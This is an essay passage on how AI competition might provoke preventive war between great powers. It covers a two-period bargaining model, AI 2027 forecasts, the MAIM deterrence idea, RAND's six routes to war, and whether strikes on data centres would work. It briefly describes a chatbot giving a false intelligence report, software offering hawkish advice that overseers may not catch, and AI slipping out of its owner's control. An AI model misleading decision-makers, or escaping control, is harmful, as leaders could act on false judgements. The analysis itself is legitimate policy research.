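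A 1993 dispute shows how talking can help even then. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American officials raised the matter with Beijing, and after weeks of argument inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The accusation angered China for years, but nobody boarded the ship by force. A similar inquiry in 2026 would have exposed the chatbot's mistake, though it would have revealed to Beijing that American intelligence was watching the ship. It would also have taken time, which commanders may have felt they didn't have during a war.

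## Forecasts of a decisive AI lead and the temptation to strike early

Hotlines and incident channels help when both governments want to avoid a war. They do little if one government expects its rival to become much stronger and would rather fight now than later, which is the motive for a preventive war. AI could soon give one great power a decisive lead, according to several well-known forecasts.

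### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Suppose two states dispute a prize that is worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.3 in the second period. A war settles who holds the prize in both periods. It costs the declining state a and the rising state b.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect 2 × 0.9 − a. The rising state can try to buy it off by handing over the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will give up at most 0.3 + b, because beyond that it would rather fight. The declining state therefore attacks if

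1.8 − a > 1 + 0.3 + b

This holds whenever the total cost of war, a + b, is below 0.5. The rising state would promise more, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

| Declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to | It attacks if total costs are below | Result if costs are 0.6 | Result if costs are 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Peace possible | Peace possible |
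| 0.5 | 0.3 | Peace possible | War |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Peace possible | War |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | War | War |

When the total cost of war is 0.6, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will drop below 0.2. When the cost is 0.2, a drop below 0.6 is enough. Lower war costs therefore make a fast shift in power more likely to cause an attack, because a state that would tolerate a rival's large gain when costs are high will fight over a moderate one when they are low.

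Nuclear weapons make peace easier to sustain, as they did in the one-period model. If nuclear war again costs each side ten times what the prize is worth in one period, a 2% risk of it raises the total cost of war from 0.2 to 0.6. Peace is then possible even if the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3.

The declining state also has to believe that the shift is coming, but the lower the costs of war, the less evidence it needs before it attacks. Suppose its chance of winning a war will either fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.9, and the two sides bear equal costs. With total costs of 0.2, it attacks only if it thinks the fall is more likely than not. With total costs of 0.04, it attacks if it thinks the chance of the fall is just under one in four.

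In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies the same theory to AI and finds the problem of trust particularly severe. Countries mostly keep agreements because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them. A country whose AI gave it a decisive advantage over everyone else would have much less to fear from such losses.

### What the forecasts predict

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, describes AI taking over coding and then research at a leading American company. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, the AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

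The forecasters have since checked the scenario's AI predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July their estimate was about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They relied on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. They estimate that this acceleration is five months ahead of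 *AI 2027*.

These dates concern AI research. On war, *AI 2027* offers a scenario in which both governments move forces around Taiwan and American officials consider attacking Chinese data centres, but the two countries eventually make a deal. A good record of forecasting the pace of AI is only weak evidence that this scenario is right.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, goes into much more detail about how governments would behave, and describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize their nuclear deterrents.

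*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that comes close to a strategic monopoly, since it would threaten them whether its owner controlled the AI or lost control of it. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden tampering with the AI's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to missile strikes, though the paper considers these probably unnecessary. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that if every government understood it, none would dare to bid for dominance.

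*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts extremely powerful AI and, with care, a tense peace. To keep that peace, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance which steps they might take and to build data centres far from cities. They also suggest inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, because it depends on both sides being ready to carry one out. He expects a hair-trigger balance in which each government watches the other's laboratories for a danger point that nobody can define.

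### Six ways AI could cause a major war

In a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak identified six ways AI could contribute to a major war and concluded that none is likely to trigger one directly. According to RAND's summary, they reason that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the damage from mistakes. These reasons are stronger for some of the six ways than for others.

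AI could shift the balance of power and convince a leader that conquest had become possible. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors have often believed a new technology would bring an easy victory, as the Bush administration did in Iraq in 2003. Nuclear weapons are a strong obstacle to conquest. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet doesn't need a powerful ally to deter an invasion.

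AI could also provoke a preventive war by a state that fears falling behind. In another chapter, Mueller considers this the danger most closely tied to the AI race. But he thinks China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would interfere with that plan.

The third possibility is that AI makes aggression look low-risk. The experiments with officers and the war with Iran partly support this, but mostly for fights against opponents who can't threaten the attacker's cities.

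Economic upheaval could lead governments to start a war to distract from trouble at home. Political scientists have looked for such wars for decades and disagree about how common they are. A government facing mass unemployment would also have less money and public patience for a long war with a great power.

An AI system could start a crisis by accident, but Mueller argues there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, because leaders still have to choose to fight. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, Beijing could still have protested instead of shooting. Mueller's argument is less reassuring when leaders have only minutes to choose, as with a warning of a nuclear attack.

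Finally, software could give leaders false or hawkish advice, as the chatbot's report and the simulated nuclear crises suggest. Human oversight reduces this risk only if the overseers can tell when the software is wrong.

Six unlikely routes to war can add up to a substantial risk. If each independently had a 2% chance of causing a major war over the next decade, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 11%. The routes can also reinforce each other, as easier use of force and a shift in power do in the two-period example.

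### Can a rival see the shift coming?

A preventive attack makes sense only if a government can tell that its rival is about to pull ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying will be easy because most AI companies are so poorly protected that a single undiscovered flaw in their phones or messaging software would let spies in. Reading a company's messages might reveal what it is building, but not how powerful the result will be.

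Even insiders find that hard to judge. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts substantially twice in 2026. A foreign intelligence service would usually have worse information than either.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that deterring AI development with threats is difficult. A government has to say what it forbids, but nobody can describe a future superintelligence precisely or name reliable signs that a rival is close to it. There may be no clear line between having it and not having it. Threats may also fail to stop a country that believes the technology would bring an enormous advantage. She thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more realistic, and compares this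 to cyberwarfare, where great powers have failed to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks.

A government with poor information can still attack over a shift in power that isn't happening. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out variables that make such an attack more or less tempting. Responding to that research in *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) writes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Telling leaders how much AI could change the world might therefore both prepare them for it and frighten them into attacking.

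According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't think China is about to fall decisively behind. They view the AI race as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. If so, Beijing has little reason for a preventive attack, though its view could change quickly if it came to believe forecasts like those of November 2026.

### Would a strike on data centres work?

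A data centre is an easy target for precision weapons because it is large, can't move and uses too much electricity to hide easily. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost of the whole project to several hundred billion dollars.

Distance is a greater obstacle than accuracy to a strike on a rival's data centres. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, is about 11,000 kilometres from Beijing. A missile fired that far would look like a nuclear attack on American radar. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

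Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that an attacker needs to stop only one dangerous project, but an attack might delay that project only briefly. Suppose a country trains its best model in three months, using 20 equal data centres, and an attacker destroys 15 of them. The same training would then take a year. The attacker would have risked a great-power war for a nine-month delay, and the researchers and their methods would survive. The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 also did little to end that conflict, since the two countries were at war again eight months later.

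Hidden sabotage carries less risk of immediate war than a missile strike. It is also hard to deter with threats, since a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous doesn't expect punishment. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that a government might try them even with a small chance of success, but he expects attacks small enough to hide or deny to achieve less. Covert sabotage therefore seems more likely than missile strikes, but less likely to decide the AI race.

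Lonergan sees some promise in threatening the things AI development depends on, such as energy supplies, data centres and advanced chips. These are easier to identify than superintelligence, and a government can threaten them without knowing exactly how capable the AI has become. But the threat has to be believable, and a country that bombed a nuclear rival's power stations would invite attacks on its own.

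Some policies could also make an attack less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr also emphasizes resilience and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In the two-period example, if a declining state can limit its rival's future advantage, its chance of winning might stay at 0.7 instead of falling to 0.3. Even a war costing only 0.2 would then not be worth starting.

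### From better software to better weapons

A lead in AI changes the military balance only once it reaches armed forces. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design decisions, and train units to use the drones. People and organisations disagree about those decisions, and intelligence alone can't resolve a conflict of interests. Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to integrate advanced AI after it arrived. He also expected it no earlier than the 2030s, which now looks late, but his assumption about integration doesn't depend on that date.

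During that delay, rivals can respond. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate the advantage of being first, because competition in war forces militaries to adapt, so even a perfect intelligence would not win easily. Mazarr also expects AI to advance unevenly, so a country could lead in one field and trail in another.

Cyberwarfare is probably the fastest way to turn software into military power, because it needs no new factories. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it could find all the flaws in its own networks and disable its enemy's networks, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides could break into each other's systems, peace might become slightly more likely, because neither could trust its own forces to carry out a complicated attack.

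A country with a large conventional advantage would still face its rival's nuclear weapons, which AI is unlikely to neutralise reliably. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome often wins, so the country with better AI could still lose.

### How likely is a great-power war?

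AI forecasts come with dates and probabilities, but neither *AI 2027* nor *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a probability of war between great powers. RAND's researchers say only that it is unlikely. In an Atlantic Council survey published in early 2025, about 40% of more than 350 experts expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of experts who expected a war, which can differ from the average probability they would assign to one. If the 40% put the chance of war at 60% and the rest put it at 10%, the average would be 30%.

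A starting estimate based on history is lower. No two great powers have fought each other openly since American and Chinese troops did in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard method for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened. Applied to 73 years without such a war, it gives a 12% chance of one in the next ten years. This estimate doesn't account for AI, nuclear weapons or the dispute over Taiwan.

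Fearon doubts that anyone, including a very advanced AI, could get much better at forecasting wars between great powers. These wars are too rare to test a forecast against, and too many small events affect them. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 3%. Ten years of peace would favour the first by odds of only 1.2 to 1, so nobody could say with confidence which was right.

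### Does the 1990s comparison hold?

Forecasts of a revolution in military affairs were more accurate about the technology than about how fast it would spread or how opponents would adapt. That is a reason to be cautious about predictions of a decisive AI lead. A forecaster who takes a laboratory result as proof of military dominance may misjudge spread and adaptation in the same way.

By the 1980s, accurate American weapons had put the Soviet Union in the position of the declining state, yet it did not attack while it still had the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two other precedents for preventive action. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States carried out neither attack. Governments have been more willing to strike weaker countries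 that had no nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

However, the comparison would be misleading if AI greatly sped up engineering and manufacturing. AI is already speeding up the research that produces its successors, which guided bombs never did. If it also sped up factories and weapons tests, the years of delay that protected America's rivals in the 1990s could shrink to months. The comparison would also be misleading if the decisive weapon were software, because a country could deploy it without building anything a satellite could see.

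Forecasters have also erred in opposite directions. Those of the 1990s expected precise weapons to spread faster than they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI capabilities and found that almost everyone except AI company leaders had underestimated progress. His scores don't cover how soon armies will use AI. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons. If AI works that way, its largest military effect might come through economic growth, which would act more slowly than a new weapon and be easier for rivals to see.

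The Soviet example also depends on Moscow's confidence that it could retaliate after any attack. If a government expected a rival's AI to soon be able to find all its missiles, it would fear losing that ability more than Soviet leaders did. Its nuclear weapons would still make war terribly destructive today, but waiting would look more dangerous than it did in the 1980s.
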